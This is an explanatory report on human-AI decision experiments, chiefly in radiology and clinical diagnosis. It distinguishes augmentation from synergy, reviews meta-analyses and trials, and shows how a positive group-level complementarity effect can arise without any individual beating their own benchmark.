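# Population-Level and Individual-Level Synergy in Human-AI Decisions

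## What human-AI decision experiments compare

Human-AI decision experiments measure how well people decide when an artificial intelligence (AI) system advises them. Researchers give the same kind of problem to people working alone, to the AI working alone, and to people who can see the AI's answer before giving their own answer, and compare the results. Much of this work comes from radiology, where a doctor and an image classifier can each read the same scan separately.

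Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologist reported the probability of a given abnormality and recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. For some patients, the radiologist also saw probabilities from CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored both the radiologists and CheXpert against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates toward them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions helped when they were confidently negative and hurt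 when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

### Augmentation and synergy

A *case* is an item to decide, such as one X-ray or one exam question. A *performance score* summarizes how well a person, an AI, or a person with an AI did over a set of cases. The simplest score is the share of correct answers. Medical studies often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen sick patient as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a business task, the score may be profit.

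The scores of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI allow two comparisons. *Augmentation* means that people score higher with the AI than alone. *Synergy* is stricter and requires people with the AI to beat the *benchmark*, which is the better of the human-alone and AI-alone scores. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) draw the same distinction in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, and illustrate it with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, so there was augmentation. There was no synergy, because people with the AI scored 4 points below the benchmark, and letting the AI classify the reviews alone would have been more accurate.

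Cabrera and colleagues also ran the experiment with pictures of birds and an AI of the same accuracy. People alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%. The benchmark was now the human score, and people with the AI beat it by 9 points.

The hotel-review pattern can also occur when people read scans. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists' AUC rose from 83.04 to 83.96 (on a scale of 100) after they saw the AI's reading, while the AI alone had 85.86. The chest X-ray experiment found neither effect on average.

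Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can achieve augmentation, or better decisions than they would make alone, simply by always following it. This leaves open why the person should take part at all. One reason is that law, ethics or safety may require a human decision. A hospital that will employ radiologists in any case may also reasonably want to know only whether a tool makes them better. But if the hospital is choosing between the tool alone and the tool with a radiologist, evidence of augmentation is not enough to decide.

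Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers often show a gain over unaided humans without checking whether the team also outperforms the AI. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, for example, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) had thirteen physicians look for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 ultrasound images. The physicians' AUC rose from 68.9% alone to 90.9% with AI, which is very large augmentation. The researchers also suggest "human-AI synergy" because physicians corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but they don't compare these scores with an AUC for the AI alone. They do report that the AI disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases, and that physicians using it caught 88.5% of the abnormal findings and correctly cleared 87.9% of the normal ones. These figures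 are not strictly comparable, but they leave open the possibility that copying the AI throughout would have worked about as well.

Researchers use "synergy" for both comparisons. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses it for an improvement of 16 to 24 percentage points over the person working alone, which this report calls augmentation. Other writers, including Hemmer and colleagues, use "complementarity" for what this report calls synergy. The terms "weak" and "strong" synergy come from research on human groups. As *Collective intelligence in teams* explains, a weakly synergistic team outperforms its average member, and a strongly synergistic one outperforms its best member. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied both terms to humans and AI in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the preprint of their meta-analysis.

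### Three ways to run the experiment

The AI-alone score is usually easy to get by running the system on the cases and marking its answers. The two human scores are harder to get because a person who has seen the AI's answer to a case can no longer judge that case without its influence. Researchers have three main ways around this, and each gives different information about an individual.

Some experiments put different people in each condition. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared physicians who diagnosed radiology cases with advice from a language model to a control group who worked without it. Each physician has one score, either alone or with AI. If physicians are assigned at random, the difference between the group averages is an unbiased estimate of the advice's average effect, but the experiment can't show how a particular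 physician would have done in the other group. The estimate also tends to be imprecise because people differ so much to begin with. Physicians who saw the model's standard output scored 5.0 percentage points above the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.8 to 11.8 points. Agarwal and colleagues rejected a design that relied only on such comparisons because, at the rates radiologists charge, they could not afford enough participants to detect anything but a very large effect.

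When an experiment uses separate groups with and without AI advice, researchers have to infer whether people followed the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of several earlier experiments, tracks whether individual participants accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation only where the same person had answered both without and with it. For experiments with separate groups, it takes the difference between the two groups' average decisions on each case and treats a shift toward the AI's recommendation as acceptance.

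The second way is to observe the same people in both conditions. In one of two designs that Agarwal and colleagues used, 159 radiologists each read fifteen patients' cases in each of four conditions (with and without AI, with and without the patient's clinical history), in random order, and never saw the same patient's case twice. This gives every radiologist a score without AI and a score with AI. The two scores are based on different patients, however, so a difference for any one radiologist may only mean that one set of cases was harder. These differences in difficulty average out over many radiologists.

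In the other form of the experiment, thirty-three radiologists read sixty patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. This gives the researcher the same person's judgment of the same case with and without AI. Researchers call the gap between sessions a *washout* because it is meant to let the memory of the earlier reading fade; Morisset and colleagues waited 28 days. The comparison depends on that forgetting. Agarwal and colleagues checked it and found that radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen in the current session, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier one.

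The third way omits the gap. A person answers, sees the AI's advice, and may then revise. Steyvers and Kumar call this the sequential paradigm, and decision scientists call it the Judge-Advisor System. The alternative is *concurrent* advice, which appears with the case. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read the AI's prediction with an explanation and gave a final prediction and a new confidence rating. The same procedure works with batches of cases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed forty cases alone and reassessed them later the same day with a language model's suggestions.

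This design shows more about one person than any other design does, because the researcher has the first judgment, the advice and the final decision for every case and can mark each as right or wrong. This record is called the *reliance pattern*. It distinguishes a physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's correct one from a physician who replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, although both took the advice.

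The drawback of the revise protocol is that the final decision is always a second look at the case. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists read fifty patients' cases first without AI and then with it, and they acknowledge that this design alone cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of rereading the case. They needed their other two designs to rule out a learning effect. Answering first may also change how people think about a case. Steyvers and Kumar cite some studies in which it improved accuracy, presumably by making people reflect for themselves, and others that found no difference. Results from the revise protocol may therefore not hold in a clinic where the AI's reading is on the screen from the start.

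The protocol also assumes that each case is independent of the others. Suppose a shopkeeper decides to order 40 coats, sees the AI recommend 60, and changes the order to 60. The next week's stock then depends on the AI's advice, so even the shopkeeper's first answer that week responds to a situation that working alone would not have produced. After a few weeks, the first answers no longer show how the shopkeeper would have performed alone. For this reason, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, an experiment on ordering stock, did not use the protocol and observed each participant in only one condition on any given problem. Replaying the whole season with the AI's help would not fix the comparison, because the shopkeeper would remember the demand.

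### Averaging over people and averaging over cases

Whatever the design, the raw result is a grid with a row for each person and a column for each case. An invented example with three doctors and four scans can show what happens when researchers reduce the grid to one number.

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
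| Doctor B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Doctor C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 25% |
| Share of doctors right | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| AI alone | wrong | right | right | wrong | 50% |

The average over people is the mean of the three doctors' scores. The average over cases is the mean of the four scans' scores, where a scan's score is the share of doctors who read it correctly. Both averages are 50% here. They are equal because every doctor read every scan, and they could differ if some doctors had read more scans than others.

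The more important difference is in what can be seen one step before the final number. The doctors' separate scores show that Doctor A is better than the AI and Doctor C is worse. The scan-by-scan shares show that all three doctors caught Scan 1, which the AI missed, and that most of them missed Scan 3, which the AI caught. The overall score of 50% for both doctors and AI hides both facts. Hemmer and colleagues work at the level of individual cases, comparing which partner was more accurate on each one.

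Real differences between people can be as wide as the invented ones. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, six groups of readers with different levels of experience had unaided AUCs from 0.607 to 0.908, while the AI had an AUC of 0.965. A single average for "humans alone" would accurately describe the performance of hardly any of those readers.

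The two averages also have different uncertainties. How far a result extends to other doctors depends on how many doctors took part, and how far it extends to other patients depends on how many cases they read. Agarwal and colleagues accounted for both by calculating margins of error that did not treat readings by the same radiologist, or of the same patient, as independent evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues weighted experiments only by the variation across participants. They list this as a limitation because some experiments measured accuracy on 500 different images and others on as few as 15. On a test of 15 images, one lucky guess raises a person's score by almost seven percentage points.

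Occasionally a study is small enough to report results for each person. In *Ultrasound-based deep learning radiomics for enhanced axillary lymph node metastasis assessment*, a junior radiologist's AUC rose from 0.71 alone to 0.82 with the model's help, and a senior colleague's rose from 0.75 to 0.85. Both remained below the model's own AUC of 0.95. Larger experiments usually average over people before choosing a benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues, for instance, use whichever of human and AI did better on average. A team average above that benchmark does not show whether any single person did better with the AI than both that person alone and the AI alone.

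## Synergy measured on averages

Baek and colleagues, following Hemmer and colleagues, measure synergy on averages with a single number, the *population-level effect*:

CE = mean score with AI − max(mean human-alone score, AI-alone score)

where "max" means the larger of the two scores in parentheses. The letters stand for "complementarity effect".

A positive CE means that people using the AI scored higher on average than both people alone and the AI alone. In Cabrera's bird-picture experiment, CE was 90 − 81 = +9 percentage points. There may still have been no individual who beat both their own solo score and the AI's, because CE can also be positive when people weaker than the AI adopt its answers and stronger people ignore them.

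A CE of zero means that people with the AI matched the benchmark on average. This would happen if everyone copied an AI that was better than they were, or ignored one that was worse. It would also happen if some people's gains over the benchmark cancelled out other people's losses.

A negative CE means that either people alone or the AI alone would have scored higher on average than the two together. It does not necessarily mean that the AI made people worse. If the AI scores higher than the average person, CE equals augmentation minus the AI's lead. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI led by 18 points and people gained 14, so CE was −4. If the average person scores higher, CE equals augmentation.

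The AI-alone score can vary too, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Baek and colleagues therefore define this score as the AI's expected performance. In their stock-ordering experiment, they ran the language-model agent 100 times on each problem and averaged the results.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The main historical baseline is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 74 of the 5,126 papers they found met their criteria. These papers covered 106 experiments, each with a score for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the meta-analysis included 370 comparisons, or *effect sizes*.

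Some of these experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers could not simply average the CEs. They converted each comparison to *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two means in standard deviations:

g = J × (mean 1 − mean 2) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within the two groups. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the standardized difference. With 20 people in each group, it is about 0.98. For synergy, mean 1 is the score with AI and mean 2 is the benchmark, so g has the same sign as CE. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 is a shortfall of about 2.3 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same shortfall in points gives a smaller g when participants differ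 more from one another, so g does not directly measure how many extra cases people got right.

Compared with people alone, people with AI did better, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Compared with the benchmark, they did worse:

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
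| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People stronger than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Participants chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as text or an image, in creation tasks. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and their interval includes zero. The data therefore support the claim that creation tasks went better than decision tasks, but don't establish synergy in creation tasks.

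The larger difference depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall may also be better at judging when to trust it. People improved more on their own unaided scores when the AI was stronger (g = 0.74), but they still performed worse than the AI alone.

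The overall result does not depend on any one study, since the synergy estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when each experiment or paper was left out in turn. But the effects varied a great deal. The researchers attribute 97.7% of the variation in synergy to something other than sampling error, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular hospital or task. They also found signs that journals favor studies showing augmentation, which may have inflated the augmentation estimate of 0.64. They found no such signs for synergy.

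The published article also dropped the preprint's terms "strong" and "weak" synergy. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee objected that when a stronger AI improves a weaker person's performance, the person benefits as they might from a search engine or word processor, but the AI usually gains nothing from the person. The referee suggested calling this "augmentation", and the authors agreed.

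### Why these averages cannot describe individuals

For each condition of each experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded the mean score, the standard deviation and the number of participants. These figures do not show how each person's score changed. Suppose two people score 50 and 70 alone, and the two scores with AI are 60 and 80. Each person may have gained 10 points, or the first may have risen from 50 to 80 while the second fell from 70 to 60. The means and standard deviations are the same in both cases, so the ordinary calculation gives the same g.

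More studies would make the average more precise but would not distinguish between the two possibilities. That requires each participant's scores both with and without AI, which experiments with a separate group for each condition cannot supply.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

Averages over a whole session can also hide improvement during it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers to see whether participants had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. They usually had little chance. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice, and no *outcome feedback* (telling participants the correct answer after they decide). Only ten of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, though they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

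Berger and colleagues estimated synergy with and without feedback, using a Bayesian analysis that averages over many statistical models. The ranges below are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the models' assumptions hold.

| Studies | Without feedback (g) | With feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

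Across all studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, and put the probability that it is positive at 84%. They also report a Bayes factor of 2.36, so the data favor models in which feedback matters by only a little over two to one.

The evidence for an effect of feedback is stronger in studies where the AI explained its advice, with an estimated difference of 0.60 (0 to 0.94) and a Bayes factor of 21. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the correct answers and learn how reliable the AI is. This could be why the 2024 meta-analysis, which combined studies with and without feedback, found no overall effect of explanations.

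The positive estimate for explanations with feedback is still fragile. Its interval includes zero, and it comes from 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. Only four of the ten feedback studies listed in the supplement to Berger and colleagues' preprint used explanations. Participants in those four predicted reoffending, classified reviews, answered law-school admission questions, or labeled images.

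None of the ten studies experimentally varied whether participants received feedback. The better results in the studies with feedback may therefore have other causes, such as easier tasks or more suitable AI. Berger and colleagues added the study characteristics from the 2024 meta-analysis to their models one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all twelve. This makes a single confounding factor less likely, but only an experiment that varies feedback could show that feedback causes synergy.

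They also examined three studies that had published answers for each case. Participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. This learning can remove a loss without producing synergy, because someone who learns to follow a better AI on every case will only match it. To outperform the AI, they would also have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

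Only three of the ten feedback studies reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. Berger and colleagues therefore call on researchers to share data for each participant and each case. Their eventual goal is a meta-analysis of individual participants, which they say would need a new search limited to studies with open data and a clear record of case order.

### Newer studies with generative AI

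The AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were mostly not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, in which AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the agents had included 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. Almost none of these papers were in the 2024 meta-analysis.

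In the update, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than the benchmark (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The average shortfall therefore persists with generative AI. The change from the 2024 estimate of −0.23 is not good evidence that synergy has become rarer, because the intervals overlap, the studies differ, and removing eight outlying experiments changes the new estimate to −0.20.

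The two new figures also rest on very different amounts of evidence. Most papers qualified without testing the AI alone, so only 171 effect sizes, about 9% of the total, allow a comparison with the benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ systematically from the rest. Their analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tends to leave out the newest models because publication takes time.

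Automated extraction adds a risk of error. An auditing agent built on a different company's model checked the figures from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers did similarly small checks themselves and call for larger independent audits.

Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed more synergy than experiments that did not divide the task (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this division as a possible route to synergy that still needs testing, because they examined many study characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to settle the question.

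### Clinicians working with language models

Some of the clearest recent tests come from medicine, but there are few of them. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. They mainly compared clinicians with a language model to clinicians without one, which measures augmentation.

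Even that comparison was uncertain. Across two studies of diagnosis and interpretation, clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, compatible with a severe loss or an enormous gain. Two other studies scored diagnosis and management together and showed an average improvement of 4.88 points (0.65 to 9.12), but the *prediction interval*, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was −31.65 to 41.42. Three studies found no overall time savings. Written records improved in quality, but about 26 to 36% contained factual errors.

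Some of the studies compared three arms, which were clinicians alone, the model alone, and clinicians with the model. Wang and colleagues report that in these studies, clinicians with the model "did not universally outperform" the model alone. Adding a clinician therefore does not always improve on the model, though there may still be synergy in particular studies. A larger meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues had a similar result. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, it covered 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care and found that teams outperformed both people alone and AI alone less often than expected.

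*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent three-way comparison. In the trial, 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, read descriptions of difficult kidney cases. A response counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. One group worked without AI. The other answered first, then saw suggestions from GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, and could revise. The group without AI was right 37.2% of the time, the group with AI 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%.

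The group with AI was right only 25.4% of the time before seeing the suggestions, well below the other group. The gain from AI was therefore 32 points over that group's own earlier score, or 20 points over the other group's score. CE is −19.6 points either way, because the benchmark is GPT-5's score.

The shortfall came mostly from physicians not taking good advice. In 178 responses, they began with a wrong answer and GPT-5 had the right one, but they corrected only 85. Of 69 responses that began correct, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The comparison with GPT-5 alone is less rigorous than the randomized one, because it does not adjust for repeated answers by the same clinician or for differences between cases. But the gap is wide enough that adjusting for these seems unlikely to show synergy.

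Bentegeac and colleagues also describe a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways for doctors to work with an AI. Doctors using either one did better than doctors using conventional resources, but no better than the AI alone. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* scored answers to five clinical cases and found no significant difference between physicians with AI and the AI alone.

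| Experiment | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Augmentation | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | +20.3 | −19.6 |
| Everett and colleagues, first method | 75% | 85% | 90% | +10 | −5 |
| Everett and colleagues, second method | 75% | 82% | 90% | +7 | −8 |
| *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (quality score) | 28.97 | 33.62 | 33.80 | +4.65 | −0.18 |

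If the physicians simply adopted the AI's answers, CE would be near zero, as it is in the last row, but the averages cannot show whether they did.

Using a strong AI does not guarantee that people will perform better than they would without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

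### Why a stronger AI raises the benchmark

While an AI scores lower than the average person, the human-alone score is the benchmark, so improving the AI doesn't change it. Once the AI scores higher than the average person, its own score becomes the benchmark, and every point it gains raises the benchmark by a point. CE then falls unless people's scores with the AI rise by at least as much.

The same people can therefore face different benchmarks depending on the model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, while the small language model Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% and the larger GPT-4o scored 71%. The benchmark was therefore 55.5% for people working with Llama and 71% for those working with GPT-4o. A score of 65% would count as synergy with Llama but as a loss with GPT-4o.

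Augmentation and CE can move in opposite directions. In the kidney trial, AI help closed about half of the 40-point gap between physicians alone and GPT-5. Suppose a newer model scored 90% on the same cases and physicians again closed half the gap. They would score about 64%, up from 57.5%. Augmentation would grow from 20 to 26 points, while CE would fall from about −20 to about −26. The physicians would make better decisions, but the case for using the model alone, judged on accuracy, would be stronger.

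Closing part of the gap between the two solo scores cannot produce synergy, because the result still lies between them. To beat a stronger AI, people must correct more wrong answers than the number of right answers they spoil, and this gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose people wrongly reject 5% of an AI's correct answers. If the AI is right on 70 of 100 cases, they spoil 3.5 answers on average and must correct about 12% of its 30 errors to make up for them. If it is right on 90 cases, they spoil 4.5 on average and must correct 45% of its 10 errors. The most they could gain also shrinks, from 30 percentage points to 10.

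In the review file published by Nature Human Behaviour, a referee of the 2024 meta-analysis predicted in 2023 that human-AI teams would rarely beat the benchmark on average performance as AI improved. The referee argued that high-stakes work would still need people to catch rare but serious errors, which a measure of average performance can miss. The authors agreed that AI would probably outperform people on more tasks. In the published article, they suggest scoring decisions by how serious each kind of error is. With such a score, a doctor who overrules the AI too often could still produce a positive CE by preventing a few very serious mistakes.

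## How an average can improve when no individual beats the benchmark

A positive CE does not show that anyone did better with the AI than they or the AI could have done separately. To demonstrate this, Baek and colleagues define an *individual-level effect*, which compares each person with their own benchmark:

CE_i = person i's score with AI − max(person i's solo score, AI-alone score)

Their argument then has two premises about how people behave and two consequences:

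1. People who are weaker than the AI adopt its answers, so their score with the AI equals the AI's own score.
2. People who are stronger than the AI ignore it, so their score with the AI equals their solo score.
3. Everyone therefore scores exactly their own benchmark, and every CE_i is zero.
4. The average of these scores can still be higher than both the average solo score and the AI's score, so CE can be positive.

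Suppose the AI scores 70, and half the people score 60 alone while the other half score 80.

| | Alone | AI alone | With AI | CE_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Stronger half | 80 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 75 | 0 |

People alone average 70 and the AI scores 70, so the benchmark is 70. People with the AI average 75, which gives a CE of +5. Yet nobody with the AI scores higher than both their own solo score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues call this a *selection effect*.

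The 5 points are a real improvement, since the group makes fewer mistakes than if everyone worked alone or if the AI decided every case. But the improvement doesn't require anyone to work with the AI. A manager who knew the solo scores could reach the same average of 75 by giving the weaker half's cases to the AI and letting the stronger half work without it. CE compares the group with only two alternatives, everyone working alone and the AI doing everything, and this division beats both.

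A selection effect is possible only if some people are weaker than the AI and others are stronger. In the example, CE would be zero if the AI scored 85, because everyone would adopt its answers, and also if it scored 55, because everyone would ignore them.

### How the two effects are related

CE and the average of the individual-level effects start from the same mean score with AI but subtract different benchmarks:

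CE = mean score with AI − max(mean solo score, AI-alone score)

average CE_i = mean score with AI − mean of max(own solo score, AI-alone score)

For CE, the researcher averages people's solo scores and then takes the larger of that average and the AI's score. For the average CE_i, the researcher takes the larger score for each person and then averages. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a general relation, which is a derivation from Baek and colleagues' definitions and not a formula from their paper:

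CE = average CE_i + [mean of max(own solo score, AI-alone score) − max(mean solo score, AI-alone score)]

The expression in brackets, which can be called the *benchmark gap*, is the average of people's own benchmarks minus the group benchmark. In the example, people's own benchmarks are 70 and 80, which average 75, and the group benchmark is 70. The gap is 5 points and accounts for all of CE.

The benchmark gap is never negative. A person's own benchmark is at least as high as their solo score, so the average of these benchmarks is at least as high as the average solo score. Each person's benchmark is also at least as high as the AI's score, so the average must be too. An average that is at least as high as both numbers is at least as high as the larger of them. (This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of functions that curve upward.)

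A positive average individual-level effect therefore guarantees a positive CE, but CE can also be positive when the average individual-level effect is zero or negative. To conclude that the average individual-level effect is positive, a researcher has to show that CE is larger than the benchmark gap. In Baek and colleagues' own stock-ordering experiment, CE was about 0.05 on their profit scale, while the individual-level effect averaged only about 0.02 across the three problems.

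The gap depends only on how people and the AI score when each works alone. When the AI is at least as good as the average person, the gap equals the share of people who outscore the AI multiplied by their average lead over it. In the example, half the people lead by 10 points, so the gap is 5 points. Of the three invented doctors, who scored 75%, 50% and 25% beside an AI that scored 50%, only Doctor A outscores the AI, by 25 points, so the gap is a third of 25, or 8.3 points. When the AI is worse than the average person, the gap equals the share of people who score below the AI multiplied by their average shortfall.

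The gap is therefore largest when people differ widely in skill and the AI's score falls in the middle of their range. If solo scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap is 4.0 points when the AI matches the average person, 0.8 when the AI is 10 points better, and less than 0.1 when it is 20 points better. Halving the standard deviation to 5 points halves the 4.0-point gap to 2.0. Once an AI outscores nearly everyone, selection can explain very little, so a clearly positive CE would mean that some people beat both their own solo score and the AI's.

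This gives a rough way to check older results. In Cabrera's bird-picture experiment, CE was +9, people alone averaged 81%, and the AI scored 73%. If nobody scored below 50% alone, the most sharply divided group that averages 81% would have 38% of participants scoring 50% and the other 62% scoring 100%. The benchmark gap would then be 0.38 × 23, or 8.7 points, which is still less than 9. Real solo scores were almost certainly less divided. Unless sampling error inflated the result, some participants probably beat their own benchmark.

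The closest published formula is Hemmer and colleagues' "inherent complementarity potential". It has the same form as the benchmark gap but averages over cases instead of people. When the AI is better overall, they measure how much more accurate the person is on each case where the person beats the AI, count every other case as zero, and average over all cases. In their illustration, the AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong and the person would have got 8 of those right, so the potential is 8 cases.

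An average over cases means something different from an average over people. A person who picks the better answer on each case beats both their own solo score and the AI's, which is synergy. In a selection effect, each person makes what amounts to a single choice, for all cases, between their own judgment and the AI's. With that choice, a person can at best match their own benchmark, the higher of the two solo scores.

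### When a negative average hides synergy

Conversely, some people can show synergy even when CE is negative. Suppose that, with the same people and the same AI, the weaker half rises from 60 to 75 when using the AI and the stronger half falls from 80 to 62. The average with the AI is 68.5, which is below the benchmark of 70, so CE is −1.5. Yet the weaker half scored 15 points above their solo score and 5 points above the AI's.

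The relation between the effects still holds. CE_i is +5 for the weaker half and −18 for the stronger half, an average of −6.5. Adding the benchmark gap of 5 gives −1.5.

A hospital that saw only the CE might abandon the AI. It would do much better to give the AI only to the weaker half, which would raise the average to 77.5. Trials of medical treatments can mislead in the same way. As *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* points out, if a treatment helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, its average effect will be close to zero however large the trial.

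### Do people adopt and ignore advice as the argument assumes?

Baek and colleagues' example shows that a selection effect is possible. Whether it explains a particular result depends on how closely people's behavior matches its two premises, that people weaker than the AI adopt its answers completely and that people stronger than the AI keep their own. Stronger people might keep their answers out of habit or pride, but if they are deciding on the merits, they need to know that they are better than the AI.

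*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tests the first premise well. The researchers asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs of faces and give the probability that each person was over 21. For 493 participants, half of the photographs came with an AI's estimate. The other 239 participants never saw the AI's estimates. The researchers told the first group that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, so to decide how far to rely on it, participants mainly had to judge their own skill. They received no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to correct a wrong judgment of that skill.

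The AI was as accurate as the top 6% of people working alone, but 68% of the people with the AI scored lower than they would have by always following it. Only 6% of their answers were within a percentage point of the AI's probability, compared with 2% among people who could not see it. If the first premise held, nearly everyone would have adopted the AI's answers and matched its score.

That last comparison is strict, because someone can accept the AI's verdict that a person is over 21 without copying its exact probability. The online appendix allows a fairer one. There, Caplin and colleagues separate the photographs that the AI classified correctly from those it got wrong:

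| | People alone | People with AI | If everyone adopted the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| AI wrong | 53% | 36% | 0% |

People moved about 45% of the way toward the AI's accuracy when it was right and about 33% of the way when it was wrong. They followed it somewhat more often when it was right, but were far from fully adopting its answers in either case.

On average, the result was augmentation without synergy. Accuracy rose from 65.5% without the AI to 72.4% with it. In the appendix, 44,536 answers are about photographs the AI got right and 13,877 are about photographs it got wrong, so the AI's accuracy was about 76% and CE was about −4 points. Selection could have changed this figure very little. Even if the top 6% of people had beaten the AI by 5 points on average, the benchmark gap would have been only 0.3 points.

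Partial adoption is also normal when the advice comes from people. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants who made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. On average, participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. These averages could come from people who all move part of the way, or from people who take the advice outright on some questions and ignore it on others. Neither pattern is the full adoption that the argument assumes.

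### Misplaced confidence

Many people also misjudge how good they are. In the face-judging experiment, 79.5% of people working alone were overconfident. Across all participants, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Caplin and colleagues found that the people with the lowest accuracy were also among the worst at judging it. The people who would gain most by adopting the AI's answers therefore often did not realize it.

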